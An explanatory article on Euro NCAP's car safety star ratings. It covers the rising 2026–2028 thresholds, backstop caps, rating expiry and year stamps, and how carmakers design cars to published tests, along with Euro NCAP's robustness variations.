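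Some of the first cars to go through the 2026 tests have similar scores. Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026) gave the results of the BMW iX3 and the ZEEKR 7GT, and Euro NCAP (2026) added the AION UT, a small electric car from China. All three got five stars in 2026. If their scores stayed the same and no other restriction applied, the later thresholds would separate them:

| Car | Safe driving | Crash avoidance | Crash protection | Post-crash safety | Stars in 2026 | Stars under 2027 thresholds | Stars under 2028 thresholds |
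|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example car | 62 | 74 | 85 | 85 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Example car with 66 in safe driving | 66 | 74 | 85 | 85 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| AION UT | 66 | 74 | 91 | 88 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| BMW iX3 | 73 | 83 | 86 | 95 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| ZEEKR 7GT | 79 | 89 | 93 | 95 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The AION UT would need compensation to keep four stars in 2028, and the ZEEKR would need one borrowed point to keep five.

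The CUPRA Raval shows the limits of the rule. With standard equipment it scored 58 in safe driving and 66 in crash avoidance, two and four points below the 2026 thresholds for five stars. Its crash protection score of 91 could have made up the shortfall in crash avoidance, but not the one in safe driving. Crash avoidance had no surplus points to make up that shortfall either, so the Raval got four stars.

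These rules make some points far more valuable to a carmaker than others. Raising the example car's crash protection score from 85 to 100 would still leave it with three stars in 2028, while four more points in safe driving would earn it a fourth.

### Backstops

A car can meet every threshold and still have a dangerous flaw. Euro NCAP therefore has backstops, which cap a rating or take away points regardless of the other scores.

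The simplest cap concerns injuries. Euro NCAP colours each part of a dummy's body according to the measured risk of injury, and red is the worst result. If a critical body region such as the head or chest is red in a crash test, the car can't get more than four stars. Results from computer simulations don't trigger the cap. In the tests of pedestrian and cyclist protection, it applies only if every test point for a body region is red. The 2009 scheme instead gave no points for a test in which certain dummy readings exceeded a limit.

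Under another rule, a car that earns fewer than 10 of the 20 points for protecting pedestrians and cyclists in an impact gets none of the 20 points for detecting them in the frontal part of crash avoidance. Without this rule, the move to four stages would have let a carmaker neglect the shape and softness of the car's front and make up the points with sensors and braking systems. The previous scheme had a similar condition, set at 18 of 36 points from 2020.

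In cars with assisted driving, the system must earn at least half the available points for monitoring the driver and at least half for cooperating with the driver's steering and other inputs. If it fails either requirement, the car loses all 30 points for driver engagement and can score at most 70 in safe driving. In 2026 and 2027 that could still be enough for five stars. In 2028 the same penalty rules out five stars because the threshold is higher, and even five borrowed points would bring the score only to 75.

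Euro NCAP also checks whether a car can carry children safely and deducts any shortfall from the crash protection score. It has a new power to withhold a rating over poor driver acceptance but has not set a numerical threshold for doing so, so a carmaker cannot calculate in advance whether its car will pass.

### Smaller penalties and optional equipment

Euro NCAP can also phase in a requirement without changing the thresholds. The frontal crash test it introduced in 2020 included a compatibility penalty for cars likely to seriously harm the people in the other vehicle. The full penalty was 8 of the test's 16 points, but Euro NCAP halved it to 4 for the introductory period.

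The test counted for 8 of the 38 points for adult protection, so each of its 16 points was worth half a point in the rating. The full penalty would have taken four rating points from a car, or about 10.5 per cent of the adult score, while the halved penalty took about 5.3 per cent. A car could lose only 7.6 rating points and still meet the five-star threshold of 80 per cent, and the full penalty would have used up more than half of them. Halving it let carmakers see how their designs performed before the result could affect the rating so much. It also meant that a car could harm others in a collision and lose few points.

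Euro NCAP also phased in how widely a safety system had to be fitted. In 2009 a system counted if it was standard on 85 per cent of the cars sold, and Euro NCAP planned to raise this to 100 per cent by 2012. A carmaker could earn one of the three points for stability control by making it standard on as few as half of its cars, but five stars still required 85 per cent.

Since 2016 only standard equipment has counted towards the basic rating, but a carmaker can ask for a second rating with an optional safety pack. Under the 2018 rules the basic version had to have at least three stars, and the carmaker had to offer the pack on every variant in every European market. At least 25 per cent of the cars sold in the first three years had to have the pack, and 55 per cent in the next three. The CUPRA Raval got five stars with its pack, scoring 72 in safe driving and 77 in crash avoidance. Aled Williams,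 Euro NCAP's programme director, called this a compromise and said that standard equipment would be preferable. A buyer who chooses the cheaper Raval gets a four-star car, but may not realise this from advertising that shows five stars.

### When a threshold is too low or too high

If the threshold is too low, the rating saturates. In November 2025, shortly before the old scheme ended, Euro NCAP (2025) acknowledged that many cars reached five stars and directed buyers to the percentages to tell them apart. The soft landing carries the same risk. Hesse (2026) reported in *Euro NCAP 2026* that nine of ten cars in a new group got five stars in November 2026.

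Announcing thresholds in advance recovers some of the detail that star ratings hide, because anyone can compare this year's scores with next year's requirements. *Škoda Peaq on huipulla myös turvallisuudessa* (Aake, 2026), a Finnish round-up of the results, described the Mercedes-Benz GLE as ready even for the following year's tests. The stars alone would not have distinguished it from the other five-star cars.

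If the threshold is too high, a carmaker may decide that five stars are not worth the cost. This is most likely for small, cheap cars, since the same sensor takes up a larger share of their price. In 2014, when AEB entered the rating, every large family car that Euro NCAP tested got five stars. RoadSafe's *Euro NCAP reveal 2014's five star cars* reported that the Škoda Fabia was the only supermini to do so, and described a split between small, price-competitive cars and larger ones. Luke Broad, Dacia's brand director in Britain, told Auto Express that safety technology adds cost and that customers should decide whether to pay for more of it.

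Neither example proves that the threshold made a carmaker give up. The makers of small cars may have needed more time, and Dacia may have set its prices with little regard for star ratings. But the weakest-area rule does make giving up more attractive, because a carmaker that considers one area too expensive to improve cannot earn another star by improving the other three. The lower star levels reduce this problem, because a company that cannot afford five stars still has a reason to aim for four.

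Euro NCAP can correct a threshold that is too low more easily than one that is too high. When a threshold is too low, the results show too many five-star cars within months, and the next increase may already be scheduled. When it is too high, a carmaker may abandon a safety system because the points are out of reach, but its low score looks the same as that of a carmaker still working on the problem.

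## Keeping old ratings from misleading buyers

Each time Euro NCAP makes five stars harder to earn, the five-star ratings it has already awarded become a poorer guide. The Alfa Romeo Giulietta got five stars in 2010 and three in 2017, according to The Car Expert's *How to understand Euro NCAP car safety ratings*. A buyer who compared the Giulietta with a new five-star car in 2016 would have seen two equal ratings. The 2026 scheme widened the gap between old and new results, and The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026* (2026) warned buyers not to directly compare ratings from before and after the change.

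Euro NCAP kept its top rating at five stars rather than adding a sixth for cars that meet tougher requirements. Its Australasian sister programme, ANCAP, which has shared its protocols since 2018, made the same choice. In CarAdvice's *ANCAP to refine message around date stamps on ratings*, James Goodwin, then head of ANCAP, acknowledged that some people had suggested extra stars. Adding stars would preserve the meaning of old ratings, but the scale would keep growing. Both programmes instead reuse the same five stars and tell buyers how old a rating is.

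### Year stamps and expiry dates

Euro NCAP stamps every rating with the year of the requirements the car had to meet, which can be much earlier than the year someone buys the car. The stamp matters even from 2026 to 2028, when the main tests stay the same, because the thresholds rise.

An expiry date requires less knowledge from buyers than a stamp, which helps only those who know that the requirements change. Euro NCAP already had expiry rules in 2013. Its *Application of Star Ratings* (2016) explains that ratings had been a "snapshot" with little follow-up, and that after six years the scheme would have changed so much that citing an old result "would mislead consumers". Carmakers should stop advertising a rating once it expires. Euro NCAP keeps the result on its website for people buying used cars and lists the identification number of the last car the rating covers. Identical cars built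 later are unrated.

Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025) replaced the six-year limit. A rating now lasts for the rest of the three-year period in which the car earned it, plus the next two periods. A car rated in January 2026 keeps its rating for almost nine years, until the end of 2034, and so does a car rated in December 2028, for just over six years. The new rule covers ratings from 2023 onwards, but Euro NCAP's page for buyers, *How to read the stars*, still gives the limit as six years.

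The new rule keeps ratings valid for more years, but not through more revisions. A 2017 rating remained valid through the 2018 and 2020 revisions and into the 2023 one. A 2026 rating will outlast two revisions, in 2029 and 2032. But each revision may change more because the intervals are longer, and by 2034 the 2026 rating will be based on thresholds that Euro NCAP approved in 2023.

Expiry also leaves buyers without a result. ANCAP began enforcing a six-year limit at the end of 2022. WhichCar (2023) listed the Mazda CX-5, the Volvo XC60 and other popular models that would lose their ratings at the end of 2023 while still on sale. Buyers would no longer see outdated stars, but they could not tell how well an unrated car would do in the current tests.

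### Checking whether the car has changed

A rating can also mislead buyers if the carmaker changes the car. Euro NCAP has carried out annual reviews of results published since January 2013. At first, the carmaker had to confirm that the standard safety equipment was the same and provide sales figures showing how many cars had it. Euro NCAP wanted a third party, such as the radar supplier, to back up the figures. Under the 2026 rules, the carmaker confirms either that hardware and software are unchanged, or that test scores would stay within 10 per cent of the originals and the star rating would not fall. If it does not, Euro NCAP suspends the rating or may withdraw it.

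Euro NCAP carries out a separate review when a carmaker gives a model a facelift, a partial update in the middle of its life. About four months before the new version goes on sale, the carmaker should tell Euro NCAP what has changed. In 2016 Euro NCAP wrote that if it heard nothing, it "will assume" that the car no longer met the requirements for its rating. Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Ratings* (2021) softened this to "may assume", and the current rules keep that wording.

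Neither review checks whether the car would earn the same star rating today. A model that never changes can pass every annual review until its rating expires, no matter how much its rivals have improved.

### Old results on new models

Testing every version of a car would cost too much, so Euro NCAP lets some versions share results. The electric version of a petrol car needs new official crash tests, but a version that differs only in weight, by up to 10 per cent, needs no new data. Euro NCAP can also extend a rating to new versions years later. In December 2021, for example, it gave the plug-in hybrid Audi A6 the five stars that the A6 had earned in 2018.

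A rating can also apply to cars sold under other names. A twin is the same car under another brand, with only small styling differences. A partner has a different model name but a similar structure, so it can reuse most of the original car's crash results and is assessed separately for the rest. Both take the original car's year stamp.

Under the 2021 rules, if the tests had changed in the meantime, the carmaker had to show that the partner or twin would lose no more than one star under the new tests. For partners released in 2020 and 2021, Euro NCAP let them lose two stars. A new model could therefore go on sale with five stars even if its maker's own data showed that it would get four under the new tests.

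The 2026 rules no longer include this condition. A partner must appear within two calendar years of the original stamp, but a twin can appear until the end of the following rating period. A twin of a car rated in 2026 could go on sale in December 2031 with five stars from 2026. The stamp would be accurate, but many buyers would think the car was a new model and assume its rating was new too.

### A newer stamp without a new test

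In its 2023 review, Euro NCAP announced that from 2026 it would automatically give a car the next year's stamp if the car already met that year's requirements for the same number of stars and the tests had not changed. Based on its published scores, the BMW iX3 could have its five stars restamped for 2027 but not for 2028. If the tests had changed, a carmaker could ask Euro NCAP to recalculate the rating.

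This would give carmakers a reason to meet later thresholds early, which they did not have in 2011. But neither the 2025 protocol on applying ratings nor the Euro NCAP overall protocol of July 2026 mentions automatic restamping, so it is unclear whether Euro NCAP kept the plan. Euro NCAP had also said that a new stamp would in effect add a year of validity. Under the current expiry rule, all ratings from 2026 to 2028 expire together, so a new stamp would not extend a rating.

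### Software that changes after the test

A carmaker, like an AI developer, can change its product after the test with a software update. The update could alter when the car brakes or how strongly it steers back into its lane. Under its current rules, Euro NCAP tests each car with the latest software and publishes the version number shown to the driver on the car's screen. The laboratory checks this number before each test.

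An owner can compare the numbers but can't tell from a different number whether the update changed the emergency braking or only the radio. Euro NCAP relies on the carmaker to report relevant changes at the annual review, by which time cars may have been running the new software for months. The rules do not require a new track test after each update.

Improvements can also go unrecorded. During a rating period, a carmaker can ask for a reassessment only if it expects the score in at least one stage to rise by 10 per cent or more. If the score rises by less, the original result stays on the website.

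Carmakers can also use software to switch off equipment when a customer stops paying for it. Euro NCAP does not count safety equipment that requires a paid subscription. If equipment that counts towards the rating needs a subscription, the carmaker has to provide that subscription free for as long as the rating is valid, and for at least six years for each car registered in that time.

### Three old models with no stars

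Euro NCAP sometimes retests an old model, and the new result can be much lower than the original rating. The Fiat Punto earned five stars when it went on sale in 2005, but in December 2017 it became the first car to get zero. According to The Courier's *Fiat Punto becomes first car to score zero star safety rating* (2017), Fiat had made no major revisions to the car since its launch.

Those stars predated the combined rating and covered only adult protection. According to Euro NCAP's *Fading Stars* (2017), the Punto still did well enough for at least two stars in protecting adults, children and pedestrians. But it scored nothing for safety assistance, because its only relevant standard equipment was a seat-belt reminder for the driver, and the weakest-area rule reduced its overall rating to zero stars. The Punto's rating therefore fell mainly because of what Euro NCAP had added to the test.

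Fiat replied that the Punto had been the first five-star car in its class when it launched twelve years earlier, as Autocar India's *Fiat Punto gets Euro NCAP’s first ever zero star rating* (2017) reported. That old rating did not help buyers choose between the Punto and superminis that now had advanced safety systems as standard. An old model does not have to lose all its stars. Euro NCAP tested several other facelifted cars at the same time, and most dropped to three stars, but the Toyota Yaris kept its five.

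The Fiat Panda got zero stars a year later. Euro NCAP had last tested it in 2011, and its only points for safety assistance again came from a seat-belt reminder. Euro NCAP's *Panda, Wrangler off the Pace in Latest Safety Ratings* (2018) also reports one star for the Jeep Wrangler, a new model, so age was not the only reason for a low rating.

The Renault Zoe, an electric supermini, earned five stars in 2013 and none in December 2021, after both the tests and the car had changed. A 2020 facelift had improved the battery, but Renault had replaced a side airbag that protected the head and chest with one that protected only the chest, according to Euro NCAP's *Renault Laguna’s Legacy Ruined as ZOE and Spring Debase Electric Car Safety* (2021). In the side pole test, the dummy's head hit the pole. Auto Express' *Renault Zoe awarded zero star Euro NCAP safety rating* described the car's adult protection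 score of 43 per cent as the lowest in eleven years.

Renault said the Zoe was safe and met the legal requirements, according to Honest John's *Renault Zoe given zero-star rating in latest Euro NCAP test* (2021). It added that Euro NCAP had changed its protocols five times since 2013, and that a car with the same equipment could lose up to two stars each time. Changes to the tests explain part of the Zoe's fall, but not its loss of head protection. The car scored 14 per cent for safety assistance, when five stars required 70, so it would have lost its fifth star even with the old airbag.

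Renault also listed systems it had added, including emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists, while Euro NCAP found no meaningful crash-avoidance technology. Both could be right if the systems were not standard on every version, because they would then not have counted toward the basic rating.

The Zoe's 2013 rating had already passed the six-year limit by the time of the facelift. Expiry could remove the old stars, but only a new test could measure how the weaker airbag affected the driver's protection. Such tests may now come later, because under the current rules only the carmaker can nominate a model that still has a valid rating. Euro NCAP tested the Panda again after seven years, but if a car earned its rating in early 2026 and did not change, only its maker could have it tested again before 2035.

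### Who understands the year stamp?

The best evidence comes from Australia and New Zealand, where ANCAP introduced year stamps in 2014. *Communicating the Value and Maintaining Relevance of a Five Star Safety Rating* (Goodwin and Robson) reports a 2016 survey of 1,024 new-car buyers in which 57 per cent were aware of the stamp but only 28 per cent understood it. In a 2023 survey, 48 per cent identified its correct meaning (ANCAP 2024). The two surveys may have asked the question differently, so the improvement is uncertain. In the 2023 survey, 88 per cent called the stamp useful, so at least 40 per cent found it useful without correctly identifying its meaning.

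Many buyers pay little attention to the rating. Transport for NSW's *Consumers' Perceptions of Vehicle Safety* (2024) surveyed 2,008 people in New South Wales who had recently bought a car or planned to, and only 7 per cent put the ANCAP rating among their three main considerations. Honest John's *Have Euro NCAP ratings had their day?* (2024) reported that fewer than one in five new-car buyers in Britain said they would check the Euro NCAP rating, and that nearly three in four thought all modern cars should meet the highest safety standards. A buyer who never looks up the rating is unlikely to check its date, though the British figures do not measure how many buyers understand the stamp.

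In 2018 ANCAP complained that many Australian brands and dealers advertised five-star ratings without the year, which it required them to state. It asked the consumer regulator to act, according to The New Daily's *Carmakers accused of misleading consumers over crash test results* (2018). Hyundai added the years to its Australian website soon afterwards, as carsales (2018) noted. Old reviews can also mislead buyers, because the motoring press rarely updates them when a rating expires.

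Company fleets can address the problem by limiting the age of the ratings they accept. Euro NCAP advises them to buy five-star cars with a stamp no more than three years old. ANCAP says many fleets set a limit of six years, but it gives no figure. NRMA's *ANCAP changes could affect your grey fleet* (2023) reports that about 60 per cent of fleet managers at an Australian conference in 2023 said they required five stars, but that figure does not show how many also limited the rating's age. In January 2029, even a three-year limit would still admit a car with a 2026 stamp, which had met the lowest thresholds of the previous scheme.

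The remedies are good enough for a fleet manager who sets a date limit and keeps it up to date, but not for a private buyer who sees five stars in a showroom and assumes they describe the car by today's standards. Euro NCAP could help that buyer by showing, next to each original rating, how many stars the car would get under the current year's thresholds. It already has the scores to do this within a rating period. After the tests change, it would need new results, and the longer validity rule gives carmakers more time before anyone else can ask for them.

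## How carmakers design to a published test, and how the tests respond

A carmaker that knows how a test works can focus its effort on what the laboratory will test. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear studied when a tester should disclose that information, using the example of police trying to stop drivers from speeding.

Suppose ten patrols each watch one mile of a 100-mile road. A driver gains 1 for every mile of speeding but pays a fine of 5 if a patrol is watching that mile. If the police keep the locations secret, each mile has a one in ten chance of being patrolled, so the fine for speeding averages 0.5 per mile. That is less than the gain, so the driver speeds everywhere. If the police announce the locations, the driver slows down on the ten patrolled miles and speeds on the other 90.

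With a fine of 20, the average cost of speeding under secrecy rises to 2 per mile, and the driver keeps to the limit on the whole road. Announcing the locations would still protect only ten miles. Announcement therefore works better when the penalty is weak and secrecy works better when it is strong, and in this example the dividing line is a fine of 10.

The police can also announce a stretch of road and hide the patrols within it. With a fine of 5, ten patrols can protect just under 50 miles, because the chance of meeting one there is slightly more than one in five.

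| Fine | Miles protected if all locations are secret | If police announce only the stretch | If police announce the exact locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | just under 50 | 10 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

In a related result, *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) showed that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional periods of especially heavy surveillance.

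Lazear applied his reasoning to schools. Students who find learning difficult may give up if an exam could cover anything, so the teacher should tell them exactly what to study. More able students learn more when they are told less precisely what the exam will cover.

In Lazear's model, applied to carmakers, the miles correspond to the situations in which a car might crash, the patrols to Euro NCAP's tests, and the fine to what the company loses through a lower rating. A new body structure is expensive, and a small chance that the laboratory will test for it may not justify the cost. But once a car has a camera, a radar and computer-controlled brakes, programming it to recognise a pedestrian in one more setting costs much less. The model therefore suggests that Euro NCAP should announce years ahead which dangers it will test for if they require new hardware, but leave the exact test conditions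 uncertain.

The model leaves out an important feature of cars, which is that a design change made for one test can also help in other crashes. A stronger cabin can protect people in many crashes that no laboratory has tried, whereas slowing down on one mile of Lazear's road has no effect on the next mile. The more widely a design change helps, the less harm there is in telling carmakers about the test.

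Later work added the possibility that the person under test knows more than the tester. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models an employer who wants effort on two tasks when only the worker knows which is easier. If the employer publishes the reward for each task, the worker concentrates too much on the easier one. If the employer instead picks at random which task will pay more and reveals the choice only after the work is done, a cautious worker puts effort into both.

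That uncertainty exposes the worker to more risk, so the worker wants higher pay. Ederer and colleagues proved that a transparent scheme is better if the worker has no private knowledge, if the worker is not cautious enough to spread effort across the tasks, or if the employer has little need for balance between them. They also described American law schools that knew how a magazine weighted its rankings. Some cut their full-time intake to raise median test scores and created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

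Euro NCAP is in a similar position to the employer, because a carmaker knows better than any laboratory where its braking system is weak, and buyers need the system to work in situations beyond those tested. But a carmaker has to plan a launch around the expected rating, so it has good reason to object if the last star depends on luck.

### When designing to the test is what buyers need

The rollover protection check that Euro NCAP added in 2026 is a good example of a test that carmakers can safely know in advance. A car may roll for several seconds, so its side-window curtain airbags must stay inflated much longer than in a simple side collision. Many curtain airbags in European cars are unsealed and protect only against the first impact. Ellway and colleagues expect carmakers to replace many of these with sealed ones and add the sensing needed to trigger them in a rollover.

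A carmaker that fits sealed airbags purely for the points still gives buyers better protection, because the airbags hold their pressure whichever way the car rolls and whether or not the car has hit another vehicle first. According to research that Ellway and colleagues cite, rollovers account for less than 10 per cent of accidents with severe injuries but about a quarter of serious injuries to occupants.

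Euro NCAP can also choose a test case so difficult that a car that passes it would also pass easier ones. Some cars lift the bonnet or inflate an external airbag when they hit a pedestrian, and a carmaker might set the trigger to respond only to a typical adult. Since 2011 Euro NCAP has based its assessment on the pedestrian hardest for the system to detect. It has evaluated 111 vehicles with such systems.

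This approach requires engineers to know which case is hardest, and that depends on the technology. A pedestrian who barely triggers a contact sensor may be easy for a camera to see, and the reverse can also be true. For emergency braking, there may be no single hardest case for all cars.

### Cars that suit the dummy

Seat belts and airbags are an example of design that follows the test too closely. According to Ellway and colleagues, carmakers design them mainly for a mid-sized man because the law requires nothing more. A belt that gives way at the right force for him may press too hard on the chest of a small, older woman and may not hold back a much heavier man. In its 2022 roadmap, Euro NCAP acknowledged that any bias in crash testing carries over into the cars.

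It is less clear how much harm this bias causes. Euro NCAP cited studies of newer cars that found no significant difference between men and women in overall protection against severe injury, though women more often injured their arms and legs in frontal crashes. Many carmakers already used dummies of several sizes in their own development work.

Euro NCAP's own rules sometimes caused problems. It checked that head restraints reached high enough for tall people but overlooked the shortest occupants. Critics called the criteria counterproductive for protecting women against whiplash. Since 2026, Euro NCAP has required head restraints to have enough structure to support the heads of both short and tall people.

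The clearest documented case of designing to the test concerns WorldSID, the dummy that Euro NCAP has used in side impacts since 2015. If the dummy's arm lines up with its top rib, the arm can push that rib in much further. Ellway and colleagues report that a tiny change in the arm's position can raise the compression from about 20 to 40 millimetres, which raises the estimated risk of chest injury from 0 to 50 per cent. Carmakers responded with measures that lift the arm above the rib, and the problem also influenced their side airbag designs.

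Lifting the arm makes the dummy's readings more consistent, but there is no evidence that it makes a real person safer. The carmakers weren't necessarily acting in bad faith, since a car with good protection could lose points because a dummy's arm had moved slightly, and they needed a way to avoid that.

Euro NCAP now allows a different assessment of that rib if the carmaker warns of the problem before the test and shows that only the arm is loading the rib. The carmaker must also supply simulations with a human body model, which has a more realistic chest, to show that changes in arm position do not increase the danger. This lets engineers concentrate on protecting people, but Euro NCAP has to rely on the carmaker's simulations to decide when to make the exception.

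Euro NCAP now tests frontal crashes with occupants of different sizes, so a carmaker can no longer earn all the points with a belt and airbag that behave the same way for everyone. In the 2026 offset test at 50 km/h, the driver is a dummy of a mid-sized man and the front passenger is a dummy of a small woman. In the slower full-width test, the two dummies swap seats. Sled tests and computer simulations add a large man and a more severe crash at 56 km/h.

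Testing more body sizes also means relying on less certain measurements. The large male dummy's chest readings varied so much that Euro NCAP set more lenient limits for them. Euro NCAP lacked reliable curves linking chest compression to injury when it set limits for the mid-sized THOR dummy, a newer design, so it based them largely on how stiff its ribs are compared with an older dummy's.

### The frontal test that encouraged stiff cars

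Euro NCAP's original frontal test used a fixed barrier. At the same speed, a 2,000-kilogram car carries twice as much energy into the barrier as a 1,000-kilogram car. If their crumple zones are the same length, the heavier car's front must resist with about twice the force. When the two cars hit each other, the lighter car's weaker front tends to collapse first.

This is why the test encouraged stiffer large cars. Euro NCAP acknowledged in 2009 that running the test at a higher speed than the law required had made the problem worse. It added that buyers could use the result only to judge how a car would protect them in a collision with another car of about the same size.

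In 2020 Euro NCAP replaced the fixed barrier with one on a 1,400-kilogram trolley. The car and the trolley move towards each other, each at 50 km/h. If they stay together after the impact and do not spin, the velocity of a 1,000-kilogram car changes by about 58 km/h, and that of a 2,000-kilogram car by about 41 km/h. The test therefore reproduces the advantage that heavy cars have in real collisions.

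By itself, this would reward carmakers for adding weight, which the compatibility penalty is meant to prevent. The laboratory calculates the penalty from how the car deformed the front of the barrier and how abruptly it slowed the trolley. The new barrier still represents only one opposing vehicle, with one weight and one speed.

### Emergency braking outside the standard test

Fonseca Alexandre de Oliveira pointed out that the dummy in Euro NCAP's pedestrian tests crosses in a straight line at constant speed. Real pedestrians hesitate, change direction and wear many kinds of clothing. In 2022 Euro NCAP itself described the conditions on its test tracks as "very idealised".

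The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied how clothing and street lighting affect automatic braking for pedestrians at night. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) tested the 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Each car drove at 40 km/h toward an adult dummy crossing its path. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The researchers also varied the lighting from none to 20 lux.

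Auto Service World reported that the Honda hit the dummy in 84 per cent of the runs and the Mazda in 88 per cent. The Subaru stopped in time in every run but one, according to Carrier Management (2025). In that run the dummy wore reflective strips, and the car still slowed by more than 80 per cent. Kidd said moving strips help human drivers recognise a person but had probably confused the cars' sensors. It is hard to predict which pedestrian will be the most difficult for a car, because clothing that makes someone easier for a driver to see can make that person harder for the car to detect.

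The American motoring club AAA tested cars from 2024 and 2025 by driving them at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards a crossing adult target, by day and by night, with the target in ordinary or high-visibility clothing (*Fact Sheet*, 2025). AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports that the cars avoided 60 per cent of night-time collisions, compared with zero in 2019. With high-visibility clothing, some systems did better at night and others failed to detect the target at all.

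These results show that a system can brake well for one pedestrian and badly for another, but they do not show that carmakers tuned the systems to a rating. The cars were American versions, and the IIHS study covered only three models. A system can be unreliable at night because detecting people in the dark is difficult. To find evidence of tuning, a researcher would have to compare how systems perform in the tested situations and in equally hard ones that earn no points.

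Euro NCAP's own research comes closer to this. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes trials in which laboratories tested four cars with small changes to the standard tests. They added a speed bump, traffic cones or a parked car, dressed the pedestrian in a high-visibility jacket or a dark dress, or used two pedestrians instead of one. In other runs, they changed the angle of the target car or made the test car weave by 20 to 40 centimetres.

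Some cars that scored well in the standard test could brake much less effectively after a minor change, such as adding a parked car beside the road or a few cones, even though neither hid the person crossing. Most systems coped with moderate changes in speed or point of impact unless they had very little time to react. Palao and colleagues concluded that carmakers can optimise systems for a narrow set of test conditions. They called their research exploratory and qualitative, and a sample of four cars is too small to estimate how common the problem is.

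### Changing the conditions

Euro NCAP responded by adding robustness variations to the 2026 scheme. It also widened the range of speeds and impact points in the standard tests. In one test, a car follows another that brakes. The previous rules had four cases for this test, combining two following distances with two braking rates at one pair of speeds and one impact point. The new rules have eleven combinations of speeds and seven impact points, or up to 77 cases before any further variation.

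Some variations change how the car or the target moves. A human may steer instead of a robot, or the target may start from a different place, travel at a different speed or move in a slightly different direction. The carmaker predicts how its car will perform, and the laboratory checks a random selection of cases. In each type of test, the laboratory also picks one of these variations at random. If the car does worse than predicted with that variation, it fails the variation, and the laboratory carries out the remaining runs without it.

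Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) lists the possible variations and their exact dimensions, but carmakers don't know in advance which ones the laboratory will use. In one pedestrian test, the laboratory may start the dummy 25 per cent closer to the car's path or have it walk at 8 km/h. It may also place a bin, four bollards, two parked bicycles or a street-light pole 23 centimetres thick near the crossing point.

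A carmaker could in principle tune its software to every item on the list, but each added item reduces the work this saves over building a system that handles roadside objects in general. Euro NCAP publishes the dimensions partly so that different laboratories can repeat the same test.

Developing realistic test variations takes time and money. The Swedish innovation agency Vinnova contributed about 3.4 million kronor to a project that ran from May 2024 to August 2025 and developed variations for pedestrians crossing in front of a car (Vinnova, *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance (VERDAS)*). Staff from Volvo Cars and Toyota co-wrote the project's paper (Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*), so both companies knew about the new conditions early.

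Wider variation can also encourage bad design. When researchers moved the impact point in tests with oncoming cars, some systems would have had to react to a vehicle much further away. A car built to pass such a test might steer or brake when there was no real danger. Euro NCAP therefore limited the variation so that a collision would always be less than three seconds away when the car crossed the lane marking.

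The variations do not yet count for much in the rating. They account for about 10 per cent of the points for frontal collisions and lane departures, or about 8 of the 100 points for crash avoidance. A car that failed every variation but earned every other point would score about 92. If it also earned nothing for the more difficult speeds and impact points in those two areas, it would still score about 84, above the final five-star threshold of 80. Palao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and expect the share to rise in later revisions.

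### Relying on carmakers' own results

Euro NCAP first combined carmakers' predictions with spot checks in 2013, in tests where laboratories fire a dummy head at the front of a car. The carmaker predicts how well each point on a grid will protect a pedestrian's head, and the laboratory tests some of the points. If a carmaker has softened only a few familiar spots, the laboratory may test others.

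In 2026 Euro NCAP extended the use of predictions to full crash tests. It divides each injury measurement into colour bands from good to poor. If the measured result is within a quarter of a band's width of the prediction, Euro NCAP uses the prediction in the rating. Otherwise it uses the measured result. For a band that covers 8 millimetres of chest compression, the tolerance would be 2 millimetres.

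The tolerance prevents disputes over small random differences between crashes. It may also tempt a carmaker to predict a slightly better result than it expects. The carmaker keeps its predicted figure if the measured result is close enough, and otherwise Euro NCAP uses the measurement. Ellway and colleagues mention no extra penalty for an optimistic prediction.

Computer simulations cover combinations of people and crashes that would be too expensive to test physically. Two sled tests, which accelerate a car body fitted with its seats and belts but don't crush it, help check the carmaker's model of a frontal crash. If the simulation matches the sled results closely enough, Euro NCAP uses the model's results for other body sizes and speeds. Simulations and sled tests together provide 20 of the 100 points for crash protection.

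For protection on the far side of the car, the carmaker submits a catalogue of simulated crashes, and Euro NCAP chooses at random which ones to check on a sled, so the carmaker cannot prepare only for the checks it expects. But the score comes from the simulation, so errors that are too small to fail the check, or that appear only in crashes Euro NCAP did not check, can still affect the rating.

Euro NCAP relies most on carmakers to test variations that affect what the sensors can see, such as rain, fog, low sun and unusual clothing. For most of these, the carmaker submits data from its own driving, and Euro NCAP usually does not repeat the test. Palao and colleagues, several of whom work for Euro NCAP or its laboratories, concede that the programme is "not fully independent" in this area.

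This gap is significant because the American tests found large differences with this kind of change. In Euro NCAP's early trials, changes in movement caused problems more often than changes in what the sensors detected. But Vinnova reports that the surroundings had the greatest effect in the pedestrian tests its project studied. Palao and colleagues think it is too early to say which kind of change matters more, so the current split between physical checks and company data reflects what laboratories can test more than what is most dangerous.

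### Public roads and ordinary versions

Euro NCAP's speed-limit checks on public roads avoid some of these problems, because nobody can prepare a car for every sign and junction it will meet. ETSC welcomed them because speed assistance is only useful if the car has the right limit. The method suits speed limits because the correct answer is on a sign and a mistake during the test need not endanger anyone. Laboratories cannot test emergency braking this way, since they would have to wait for a pedestrian to step into the road. Road tests are also harder to repeat, as traffic, weather and signs change between tests.

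A carmaker can also do well in a test if the tested car has more safety equipment than the version many buyers get. In the 2000s Euro NCAP found large differences in safety equipment between cars of the same model sold in different parts of Europe. It moved towards testing the version with the least safety equipment, a step towards the present standard-equipment rule.

If a company fits curtain airbags throughout Europe only to earn a star, buyers in poorer countries benefit as much as anyone. But they may have to pay for equipment they would not have chosen, and a buyer can learn little from the basic rating about how well a more expensive version with extra equipment would perform.

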